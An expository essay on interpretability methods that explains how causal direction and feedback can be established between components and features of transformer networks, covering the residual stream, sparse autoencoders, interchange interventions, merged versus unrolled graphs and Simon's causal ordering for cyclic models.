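# Causal order and feedback between components and features of neural networks

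## Causal order in a network's computation

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, and many of its findings have a causal direction, in which one internal part of a network drives another. For example, a researcher might report that a representation of harmful intent in a user's request drives a representation of refusal. This claim is stronger than saying that the two tend to occur together. It implies that changing the harm representation would change refusal, and usually suggests that changing refusal would not change the harm representation.

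A *causal order* is an ordering of variables in which causes come before their effects. *Feedback* is influence that leaves a variable and returns to it at a later step. Variables with feedback among them have no causal order, unless one treats each variable's value at each step as a separate variable. A network's wiring determines some causal directions, so one can identify them without running an experiment.

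### The forward pass of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons), which works on each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it, so the vector after any layer is the embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added at that position so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A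 Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*.

The whole computation fits in two equations, which DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give in much this form. Let r(l, t) be the residual stream after layer l at position t, with r(0, t) for the embedding. Then

a(l, t) = r(l−1, t) + Attention_l( r(l−1, 1), …, r(l−1, t) )

r(l, t) = a(l, t) + MLP_l( a(l, t) )

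After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Attention at position t uses only positions 1 to t. Models with this restriction are called decoder transformers.

An attention layer consists of several heads, none of which takes the output of another head in that layer as input. At position t, a head computes a weight for every position up to t, forms the weighted sum of vectors from those positions, and adds a projection of that sum to the stream. Standard descriptions stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads' separate contributions harder to see. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each head.

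Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. A head in layer 2 can therefore supply input to layer 20 without the layers in between relaying it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove earlier layers' output by adding its negative.

### Components and features

Attention heads, MLP layers and neurons are *components* of the network. A *feature* is a direction in the activations that researchers interpret as representing something, such as "French text". Single neurons often make poor features because they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

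Researchers separate the mixture by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second and much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. It scores every unit, sets all but a few scores to zero, and adds up the directions of the remaining units, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sum is close to the original vector. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) uses a dictionary of 256 units, exactly 13 of which are active on any input. Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder, a related network that learns to imitate an MLP's output. Their dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model by Anthropic, have up to 30 million features.

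A network's architecture determines its components, while its features depend on a dictionary that researchers train. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore notes that a graph with features as nodes may be more meaningful to a reader than one with neurons, but depends more on the procedure that produced the dictionary. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) correctly classes sparse autoencoders as correlational, because they are fitted to recorded activations without anyone intervening on the network. How well a feature fits those activations doesn't establish whether it affects the network's computation.

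### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines Y as a direct cause, or parent, of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value X's equation gives. Parents of parents are indirect causes. If no variable is its own indirect cause, the model is acyclic and its equations have exactly one solution.

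Take three variables, where an experimenter chooses A:

B = 2A

C = A + 3B

An experimenter can *clamp* B, fixing it at a value so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If B is clamped at 0, C equals A, and A doesn't change. The experimenter can also *push* B, adding an amount to it while its usual causes still affect it. A push of 1 gives B = 2A + 1 and raises C by 3. Steering a language model by adding a feature's direction to its activations is a push. Geiger and colleagues call the clamp a hard intervention. The push belongs to their wider class of interventions, which transform the old equation instead of discarding it.

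Raising A by 1 raises C by 7, which is the *total effect*. If B is held fixed, C rises by only 1, which is the *direct effect*, so the other 6 comes through B. Judea Pearl gave general definitions of these quantities, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) lists the formulas. Suppose X changes from x* to x, and Z lies between X and Y. The natural direct effect on Y is the expected change when X moves to x while Z keeps the value it would have had under x*. The natural indirect effect is the expected change when X stays at x* while Z takes the value it would have had under x. In nonlinear models, these two effects need not add up to the total effect. The total effect can mislead even in linear models. If C were A − B/2 in the example, the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of −1 would cancel, and an experimenter who varied only A would see no change in C.

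In a transformer, the direct path from a head in layer 2 to the MLP in layer 20 is the residual stream. The indirect paths also pass through components in layers 3 to 19 or the attention in layer 20. Clamping the head and letting the rest of the network run measures the head's total effect on the MLP.

A trained network is a structural causal model. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) spells this out for simple feedforward networks, where the inputs are the outside variables and the weights determine the equation for each activation. Mueller and colleagues point out that the *computation graph*, which records which activations the network computes from which others, is by definition the full causal graph. Unlike economists and biologists, interpretability researchers therefore know the causal graph of the system they study, and they can set any activation to any value.

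### The rule of reach

Call a place in the computation, given by a layer and a token position, a *site*. For two different sites in a decoder transformer, the equations give a simple rule:

**Within one forward pass, r(l, t) can affect r(m, s) only if l is smaller than m and t is not later than s.**

r(l, t) depends only on the residual stream after layer l−1, at positions up to t. Influence therefore travels in steps, each of which goes up one layer and either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. DeLise and Cromelin draw this as a grid with layers running upwards and positions running to the right, so information flows up and to the right. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature's input is likewise a sum over nodes at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions.

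Some models also limit how far back attention extends. If each layer covers a window of W positions, one layer can carry information at most W − 1 steps, and DeLise and Cromelin get a maximum of L(W − 1) steps for L layers. The rule then has a third condition, that s − t is at most (m − l)(W − 1).

A *reverse test* intervenes on the supposed effect to see whether the supposed cause changes. For two sites in this order, the result is known in advance, because clamping the later-layer site cannot change the earlier-layer one, whatever the weights are. A study that reports an effect of a layer-5 activation on a layer-12 activation therefore needs no reverse test to establish the effect's direction.

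Features read from the same layer cannot act on each other, even at different positions. The causal graphs of Meherab and colleagues contain 226 to 260 arrows per dataset, but all their features come from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, so the arrows do not represent the influence of one layer-12 activation on another. Two features in the same layer can correlate strongly because both depend on earlier layers.

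Features in the same layer can still appear to interact. If a researcher pushes the activations along feature A's direction and reads feature B at the same site, B's score changes whenever the two directions overlap, even though the network has computed nothing in between. The autoencoder can also add interactions of its own. In a dictionary that keeps exactly 13 units, a unit that enters the top 13 displaces another. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) studies an autoencoder that computes its scores iteratively, with overlapping units suppressing one another. On synthetic data with known features, the autoencoder without this suppression recovered the true features less well as overlap grew. But the suppression happens in the autoencoder, so it is not evidence that the network has the same connections.

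The components within a layer are also partly ordered. In the equations above, the MLP takes a(l, t) as input, which contains the output of that layer's attention, so a head can affect the MLP of its own layer at the same position. Some transformers instead compute attention and the MLP in parallel, both from r(l−1, ·), so the first MLP a head can affect is in the next layer. The rule for r(l, t) is the same in both designs.

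In models with bidirectional attention, such as BERT, which fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, every position attends to every other. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) works out which positions can influence which others under arbitrary attention masks. Whatever the mask, all edges go from lower layers to higher ones, so the graph has no cycles. Positions that can reach each other form a class that has to be treated as a whole, and under full bidirectional attention that class is the entire sequence. The condition on positions therefore drops out, and only the condition on layers remains. For example, information can go from position 5 after layer 3 to position 2 after layer 4 and back to position 5 after layer 5, which is a different site from the one where it started.

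Some published graphs contain arrows from later neurons to earlier ones. In a small hand-built network that sorts points in the plane into quadrants, Bleher finds that the links that appear with the least suppression connect a quadrant's output-side neuron in both directions with two first-layer neurons. This does not contradict the rule, because his method suppresses a neuron by changing the network's input until the neuron's activation falls, and an input that lowers a late neuron will generally change early ones too. An arrow from late to early means roughly "for this neuron to be off, that one would have had to be different". He chose this method because, he argues, interventions on individual neurons link each neuron to everything downstream and so only reproduce the architecture. That is slightly too strong, since weights can be zero and a neuron can be in a range where it passes nothing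 on. His arrows help identify neurons that belong together, but they should not count as feedback.

### Computed first, readable first, influential first

Three orders are easy to confuse: the order in which the machine computes things, the order of the layers at which information first becomes readable or peaks, and the order in which components or features influence one another.

Computation order depends partly on scheduling. A machine can process a whole prompt at once, computing layer 1 at every position, then layer 2 at every position. It can also process one token at a time and store what later tokens need, as in the experiments of DeLise and Cromelin. It then finishes layer 30 at position 3 before it starts layer 1 at position 4. The layer-30 activation is computed first, but it has no path to the layer-1 activation within the pass. An activation must be computed before any activation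 it influences, but it does not necessarily influence those computed after it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares certain hand-constructed transformers to a straight-line program, in which each layer sets some values once and every later layer can access them, though it may not use them.

Readability is about probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to recover some piece of information from the activations at a given layer. Researchers then plot accuracy or feature strength against depth, see A peak at layer 4 and B at layer 10, and may be tempted to write that A leads to B. A made-up network shows what can go wrong. Let u be 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and suppose the embedding puts u into the stream, where it stays. A head in layer 3 copies u into direction A. A head in layer 6 removes it again. The MLP in layer 9 copies u into direction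 B. On French text, the readings are:

| After layer | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On other text, everything is 0. A peaks six layers before B and predicts it perfectly. Clamping A at 0 after layer 4 leaves B at 1, because layer 9 gets its input from u.

If the network is rewired so that layer 5 copies A into a third direction and layer 9 copies B from there, the table stays exactly the same, but the same clamp now gives B = 0. Reading A and B on ordinary inputs, however many, therefore cannot distinguish the two networks.

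Conversely, B may depend on some information several layers before a linear probe can find it, because the probe finds only what a linear classifier can recover, and MLPs don't have this limit.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) follows good practice by separating the question of where information is readable from the question of which layers later computation depends on. Using probes, it finds that information about a task's rule is easier to recover from what the middle layers add to the stream. To test dependence, it removes one layer's contribution from a later layer's input and measures the resulting disturbance. Readable information can also be missing from a model's answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode the direction of a causal relation without expressing it in their yes/no outputs.

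### What the architecture leaves open

The rule of reach excludes edges, but it does not establish that a permitted edge carries any information. DeLise and Cromelin accordingly call their formula a statement about possible dependence, and their experiments show how much possible and actual dependence can differ. They gave five models a prompt with a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code, and let the models store only the latest 512 positions. Once the stored state of the code had dropped out, the information could reach the answer only through later positions that had picked it up before then. All five models have such paths. Just past that point, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B, compared with 25% by chance, since there were four possible answers.

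The most exhaustive count of edges between features comes from a model that isn't a language model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) took a model of biological cells, set each of 4,065 features at layer 5 to zero in turn, and measured the change in features at layers 6, 11 and 17. It found 1,393,850 edges with an effect size of more than 0.5 and a consistency of more than 0.7. The median feature had 284 outgoing edges, the best-connected one had 2,138, and eight had none. These counts depend on the threshold, and the eight features may have had smaller effects. But the counts varied this widely even though the architecture allowed all the layer 5 features to affect the same later features.

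Language models also seem to use their components unevenly. Ameisen and colleagues can typically cut the number of nodes in a graph for one prompt by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) finds a sparse core in early layers that gives a rough prediction, and denser computation in later layers that refines it. However, a missing edge in such graphs is weaker evidence than a present one. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed when they build theirs, so their graphs omit any influence that works by changing where a head attends. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, attempts to account for this influence.

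Even a correct set of edges can leave more than one interpretation of the computation open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result that the relation between circuits (the small subgraphs responsible for a behaviour) and high-level algorithms is many-to-many. One circuit can therefore fit several accounts of which concept led to which.

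The direction of causation becomes unclear when variables span several layers. Researchers often treat a model's "confidence" or "topic" as a single *concept-level variable*, though they read it from a range of layers, so it has no single place in the layer order. Confidence at layer 5 may affect topic at layer 10, which may affect confidence at layer 15. Each effect still runs from an earlier layer to a later one. These effects form a chain in an *unrolled graph*, which has a separate node for each variable at each layer, but a cycle in a *merged graph*, which has one node for confidence and one for topic. Geiger and colleagues note that merging variables generally creates cycles, even when the original model had none.

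Concepts spread over layers are thus one of four places where feedback can arise. The second is recurrent computation, because a recurrent or looped network applies the same weights repeatedly, so a component's output can return to it as input. The third is text generation, where the token produced by one forward pass becomes input to the next, so layer 30 at one position can affect layer 1 at the next position. The fourth is training, where each component's weights adapt over many thousands of passes to what the other components currently do.

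## Mutual influence between concepts in a feedforward network

### A loop made of one-way effects

Suppose researchers read concept A at layers 4 and 8 of a network, and concept B at layers 6 and 10. Call the readings A4, A8, B6 and B10, and let the network connect them like this:

B6 = 0.8 A4 + b

A8 = 0.5 B6

B10 = 0.8 A8

Here b is everything else that contributes to B at layer 6. The numbers are made up, and the example ignores that a real residual stream could also carry A4 directly to layer 8.

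A push of 1 on A4 raises B6 by 0.8, A8 by 0.4 and B10 by 0.32. If a researcher clamps B6, the same push no longer changes A8. So A at layer 4 influences A at layer 8 through B at layer 6.

Suppose two teams study this network. One pushes A4, sees B6 rise, and reports that A drives B. The other pushes B6, sees A8 rise, and reports that B drives A. Both are right about the sites they studied. If each team also ran the reverse test on its own two sites, it would find no effect, as the rule of reach implies, and might become more confident that the influence runs only one way. To discover that B also affects A, the first team would have to push B6 and look at A8, a later copy of A.

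In the unrolled graph, these effects form the chain A4 → B6 → A8 → B10. In the merged graph, they form a loop, with one arrow from A to B and another from B to A. The merged graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that influence passes from A to B twice and from B to A once, and then stops. It also has only one weight for the arrow from A to B, which works here only because both effects are 0.8. Layers generally have different weights, so in a real network a single number may not describe both effects.

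### Which groupings create cycles

Merging the nodes of an acyclic graph into groups keeps it acyclic if and only if the groups can be ordered so that every edge between different groups runs from an earlier group to a later one. Ordering the groups by layer often works. If each group lies within one layer, or if the groups cover ranges of layers that don't overlap, edges between two groups can run only one way. In a decoder transformer, the same is true of groups that cover separate stretches of the text.

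Groups whose layers interleave don't always form a cycle. Without the effect of B6 on A8, the example would contain only A4 → B6 and A8 → B10, and the merged graph would have a single arrow, from A to B.

A cycle in the merged graph also doesn't prove feedback. Suppose A4 affects B6, and B7 affects A9, but B6 has no effect on B7, perhaps because the relevant token positions are different. The merged graph has arrows in both directions, but a change to A4 doesn't reach A9 through B. Two correct findings from different papers could produce such a cycle when combined. To establish feedback, researchers have to show that a change in A affects a later copy of A through B.

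### Bubble sort with and without a cycle

Geiger and colleagues work through a case in which the same computation looks acyclic, then cyclic, then acyclic again. Their example is bubble sort, which goes through a list from left to right, swaps two neighbours whenever the left one is larger, and repeats this until a pass changes nothing. For the list 3, 2, 1, it goes like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
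| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The most detailed causal model has a variable for every entry in this table, for the result of every comparison, and for the number that each pass is currently carrying to the right. It has infinitely many variables so that it can handle lists of any length, and unused variables take a blank value. Every variable depends only on earlier steps, so the model is acyclic.

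The first simplification removes the comparisons and the carried numbers, leaving the rows of the table, each computed directly from the row above. The new number at position i is the smaller of the old number at position i + 1 and the largest old number at positions 1 to i. The last position gets the largest number in the list. (The formula printed in the paper uses the new number at position i − 1 where it should use the largest old number, and would turn 3, 1, 2 into a list that starts 1, 1.) The model is still acyclic, because each row depends only on the row above.

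Next, Geiger and colleagues merge each column, leaving out the input row. The variable for position 1 now has the whole history 2, 1, 1, … as its value, position 2 has 1, 2, 2, …, and position 3 has 3, 3, 3, …. These variables influence one another. If position 1 is set to 5 after the first pass, the list becomes 5, 1, 3 and is sorted into 1, 3, 5, so position 3 ends at 5 rather than 3. If position 3 is set to 0 instead, the list becomes 2, 1, 0 and is sorted into 0, 1, 2, so position 1 ends at 0 rather than 1.

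The result is a cyclic process that reaches equilibrium when another pass would leave the list unchanged. Every sorted list meets this condition, so determining whether the process ends at 1, 2, 3 or at 4, 5, 9 also requires knowing the input.

The last step replaces each history with the number it settles on, which is 1 for position 1, 2 for position 2 and 3 for position 3. The equations now map an unsorted list to a sorted one and no longer contain a cycle. But this model can't represent either clamp, because it has no variable for the list after the first pass.

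Bubble sort applies the same rule on every pass, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. (Looped networks, which reuse their layers, are closer to bubble sort.) Bubble sort also continues until the list stops changing, while a transformer stops after its last layer whether or not A and B have settled. A loop between two concepts in a transformer therefore may not reach an equilibrium.

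### Grouped features in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how features affect one another on a particular prompt. In the graphs that the software library *circuit-tracer* produces, an edge is the direct effect of one active feature on another. These edges run from earlier to later layers, so the graph of individual features is acyclic. Attribution graphs can contain thousands of nodes even for a short prompt, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes, so interpretability researchers simplify them by merging related features into groups called *supernodes*.

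Researchers usually group features into supernodes by hand, according to what the features seem to mean. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* automates this step by giving a language model descriptions of the features and letting it form the groups. In 97 of 100 test prompts, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step needed to answer, such as getting from a city to its state before naming the state's capital. Probe prompting instead measures how features respond to short prompts about chosen concepts. It then puts features with matching labels into the same supernode, according to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an account of the method on the forum LessWrong.

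Grouping features by meaning can produce supernodes that span several layers. If features at layers 5 and 15 are both labeled "Texas", they belong together under such a rule, whatever the network computes in between. Supernodes can then interleave across layers, and grouping by label doesn't prevent loops between them. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* compares its groups with human ones using scores that measure how interpretable the groups are, so these scores wouldn't reveal a loop.

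Anyone with the underlying graph can check for loops by summing the edges between each pair of supernodes separately in each direction. If both totals are nonzero, the merged graph has a cycle. Longer cycles can pass through a third supernode. A diagram with one arrow between two supernodes does not rule out a loop, because whoever drew it may have shown only the stronger direction. The pruning that Ameisen and colleagues use can also hide loops, because weak effects in the opposite direction may disappear with the removed nodes.

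### Whether such loops are real

One can argue that a loop between concepts is only an artefact of description:

1. Within a forward pass, every effect runs from one site to a site in a later layer.
2. Any claim about how A and B affect each other during the pass can be restated as a claim about sites.
3. The graph of effects between sites has no cycles.
4. So the cycle comes from the decision to merge sites, and the network itself contains no feedback.

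The first three statements are true of an ordinary transformer. But the same reasoning would show that a thermostat has no feedback either. The temperature at noon affects the heater a minute later, and the heater affects the temperature a minute after that, but no temperature reading affects itself. Any process in which causes come before their effects is acyclic once unrolled, so the lack of cycles in the unrolled graph can't distinguish a process without feedback from one with it.

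This reply seems right, but the sceptic still has a better argument. The temperature at noon and the temperature two minutes later are clearly the same quantity, because one thermometer measures both and the same physical laws connect temperature and heater at every step. A4 and A8 may be different quantities that share only a name, because layers 4 and 8 have different weights and the researcher may have trained a separate probe for each.

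Whether A at two layers is a single variable is an empirical question. Matching labels alone are weak evidence that it is. A shared direction would support treating A as one variable, and is possible because all layers write to the same residual stream. The case would be stronger if changing A at either layer had similar effects on later computation. If A and B both pass such tests, saying that they influence each other is about as reasonable as saying it of a heater and a room.

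The two sides agree on the result of any intervention at a particular site, but the choice between them matters when someone wants to act on a concept as a whole. In the example, if A4 and b are both 1, then B6 is 1.8, A8 is 0.9 and B10 is 0.72. Someone who has read that A drives B might try to remove A's influence by clamping A4 at 0. But B6 is still 1, so A8 is 0.5 and B10 is 0.4. A8 keeps more than half of its earlier value because B feeds it. To remove A's influence, both A4 and A8 must be clamped at 0, which makes B10 0.

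Unlike the statement "A drives B", the merged graph at least shows that this can happen. The unrolled graph is better because it also shows where A returns. Researchers who claim that "harm drives refusal" should therefore specify which layers they mean, unless they have also looked for effects of refusal on later copies of harm.

### More than one causal order can fit

The example assumes that A is at layers 4 and 8. In practice, researchers have to find out where a network represents a variable. One way is *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, written as a small structural causal model. For adding three numbers X, Y and Z, the algorithm could be P = X + Y, followed by output = P + Z.

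To test this, a researcher chooses activations that might hold P and performs an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input, say 4 + 5 + 6, records those activations, and then runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 with the recorded activations swapped in. If those activations hold P, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers usually also train an *alignment map*, typically a rotation, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates so that P occupies only some of them.

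Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate X, Y and Z separately. At layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, the algorithms that begin with X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z all fitted to some extent. The one that begins with X + Y fitted best, probably because attention can't use later tokens, so the network can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

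An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum fitted perfectly at every layer, but it doesn't specify which addition comes first. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different intermediate quantities on different inputs, and they combine several algorithms into one model that switches between them. If they are right, this network has no single order of additions.

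More flexible alignment maps make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it.
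- The network solves the task.
- The algorithm's variables can be matched to parts of the network without violating the order in which the network computes them.

Roughly, the activations contain all the information about the input and can produce any output, so a complicated enough map can perform whatever computation the algorithm needs.

The last assumption prevents anyone from reversing the order of the layers, but a deep network still has room for many high-level orders. An algorithm that computes X + Y first and one that computes Y + Z first can both meet the condition, and then both fit perfectly. The theorem covers only acyclic algorithms, but one can unroll a loop between A and B into a finite chain, and the theorem applies to that chain if it solves the task and there are enough layers for it. With unrestricted maps, a perfect fit is therefore no evidence that A comes before B,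 that B comes before A, or that there is feedback between them.

This problem also occurs in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on completing a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, rotations located the intermediate comparisons much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear maps removed this difference. This matters for the direction of influence because researchers often infer the order of two variables from the layers where they find them.

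Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the maps let someone control its output. But they don't count every implemented algorithm as a good explanation, since a good one helps predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of pictures match by comparing the pictures within each pair first, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace some of the pictures.

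An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names not found in the training sentences. A researcher who wants to know whether A comes before B could therefore fit both orders with the same kind of map and compare them on new kinds of input. This is a sensible test, though an order that does well on it could still be wrong.

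Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows how a linear map can create an effect that the network doesn't have. Suppose one direction in the activations records the gender of a sentence's subject, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. In (gender, number) coordinates, a sentence about a man is at (−1, 0) and one about a woman is at (1, 0). If the alignment map picks out the diagonal between the two directions, replacing the man's value along that diagonal with the woman's moves his sentence to (0, 1). The number coordinate has risen to 1, although it was 0 in both sentences, so gender appears to control the verb.

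They found such a feature in Pythia-1B, a small language model, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B, for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In Llama, the swaps changed the answer as expected from the algorithm, but removing the two dimensions the map had found only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. So the feature hardly seems necessary for the task, although other components may have compensated for its loss.

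A further clue is that, in both of these cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, which the model does compute, the two directions could be aligned. The same mechanism could make A appear to affect B and B appear to affect A, so high accuracy both ways isn't enough to establish a loop.

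## Causal models that allow cycles

If two variables influence each other, the structural equation for each one contains the other. A structural causal model with such equations is *cyclic*. In an acyclic model, one can compute the variables in order, starting with those that depend on no others. This doesn't work in a cyclic model, because solving each of the two equations requires the result of the other. Economists, engineers and biologists developed much of the theory of these models because feedback is common in markets, circuits and cells. In interpretability, cyclic models might be useful for describing merged graphs, where one node represents a concept at many layers.

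### Simon's causal ordering

In 1953, the economist Herbert Simon published a method for finding a causal order in a set of equations. A single equation such as b = 2a has no direction, because it can also be written as a = b/2. Simon proposed that a set of equations can still have a direction, set by the order in which one has to solve them.

Iwasaki (1988) sets out the procedure. A set of equations is *self-contained* if it has exactly as many unknowns as equations and they determine one another's values uniquely. One finds the smallest self-contained sets, solves them, and substitutes the results into the remaining equations. Some of those now form self-contained sets of their own, so one repeats the procedure until no equations are left. Each variable depends directly on the variables in its equation that one solved for earlier. For example:

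a = 2

b = a + 0.5c

c = b − 1

d = 3c

The equation a = 2 has one unknown and is self-contained. Once this value is substituted, the equations for b and c each contain both b and c, so they must be solved together. They give b = 3 and c = 2, and the last equation then gives d = 6. So a comes first, then b and c together, then d. The pair b and c is a *cluster*, and the method gives no order inside it.

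The method uses only information about which variables appear in which equations. But each equation has to stand for a separate mechanism, and algebra doesn't preserve this. For example, substituting c = b − 1 into the equation for b gives b = 2a − 1, which leaves the solutions the same but puts b before c in the causal order.

Simon's original version is slow on large systems. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) describes a faster one by Nayak. Nayak's version pairs each equation with one of its unknowns and draws an arrow to that unknown from every other variable in the equation. Variables that can reach each other along the arrows form a cluster. In the example, b and c appear in each other's equations, so arrows run both ways between them. When several pairings are possible, they all give the same clusters.

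For a single forward pass, Simon's method returns the order of the computation graph, because each activation has its own equation, which computes it only from earlier activations. Clusters of more than one variable appear only in a cyclic model.

### How the order depends on what is fixed from outside

Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* illustrates Simon's method with the gas law PV = kT, where P is pressure, V volume, T temperature and k a constant. If the gas is in a rigid container in a heat bath, the surroundings determine V and T. One solves for those first and then for P, so volume and temperature cause pressure. If the gas is instead under a movable piston with a constant weight on it, the same law holds, but the surroundings determine P and T, and volume is the effect.

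*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) gives an even simpler example, in which a room's temperature equals the reading of the thermometer in it. If the temperature is set outside the model, it causes the reading. If someone adjusts the heating to match a broken thermometer, the reading is set outside the model and causes the temperature. The equation is the same in both cases, so it can't show which variable causes the other. Similarly, a regularity between two features in recorded activations, such as one always being twice the other, is compatible with either causal direction.

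Simon's method requires some causal knowledge to start with, because its user has to know which variables the outside world determines.

Iwasaki's main example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level is steady, three equations hold:

outflow = inflow

outflow = drain size × pressure

amount of water = constant × pressure

The inflow and the drain size are set from outside. One solves for outflow first, then pressure, then amount, so the order is inflow → outflow → pressure → amount. Iwasaki defends this order over the intuitive one, in which more water causes more pressure and so more outflow, by considering what happens if someone opens the drain wider. Outflow rises at first, but then the level falls until outflow again equals inflow. The wider drain changes the final pressure and amount but not the final outflow.

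The intuitive order returns if we replace the equation outflow = inflow with one in which the amount of water changes at a rate of inflow minus outflow. The amount of water then determines the pressure, the pressure determines the outflow, and the outflow affects the amount of water at the next moment, which completes a feedback loop. The bathtub therefore has a loop from moment to moment but no loop among its final values. Weinberger (2019) argues more generally that many causal models that don't mention time hold only at a particular time-scale.

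### A loop between two variables

Let two variables influence each other like this:

x = 0.5y + u

y = 0.8x + v

Here u and v are all other influences on x and y. They are independent of each other and have a variance of 1. Substituting one equation into the other gives x = 0.4x + u + 0.5v, and therefore

x = (u + 0.5v) / 0.6

y = (0.8u + v) / 0.6

Suppose u and v are 0, so that x and y are 0 as well. Four experiments then give these values:

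| Experiment | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clamp x at 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clamp y at 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Push x by 1 (raise u by 1) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Push y by 1 (raise v by 1) | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Clamping x cuts the loop because x can no longer respond to y, so y moves by exactly the direct effect of 0.8. The result would be the same if y had no influence on x, so detecting that influence requires clamping y.

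A push that raises x by 1 leaves the loop intact, so y rises by 0.8, which raises x by another 0.4, and so on. In total, x rises by 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or 1.67, and y rises by 1.33. Treating 1.33 as the direct effect of x on y would overestimate that effect by two thirds. Dividing 1.33 by 1.67 gives the correct value, 0.8.

The push also has an advantage over the clamp, because x moves by more than the experimenter added, which alone is evidence of a loop. If y lowered x instead of raising it, with a coefficient of −0.5, x would move by only 0.71. To detect the loop in either case, the experimenter has to know the size of the push in the units of x.

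These numbers assume that the push lasts. If x and y update in turns and the push lasts for only one step, x rises to 1, then falls to 0.4 after one trip around the loop and 0.16 after two, and continues toward 0. If the push continues, x reaches 1.4 after one trip, 1.56 after two and 1.62 after three. Steering a language model at every layer resembles a lasting push. Steering at one layer is closer to a brief push, although the residual stream carries the added vector to later layers.

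A researcher who observes only x and y would find a covariance of 1.3/0.36 and a variance of 1.25/0.36 for x, so regressing y on x would give a slope of 1.3/1.25 = 1.04. This slope differs from the direct effect and gives no sign of a loop. If u and v have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the acyclic model y = 1.04x + w, where w is independent noise with a variance of 0.8, produces the same distribution of x and y. So does a model in which y drives x with a coefficient of 0.79. No amount of observational data can distinguish the three models, and a method that learns only acyclic graphs has to return a wrong one.

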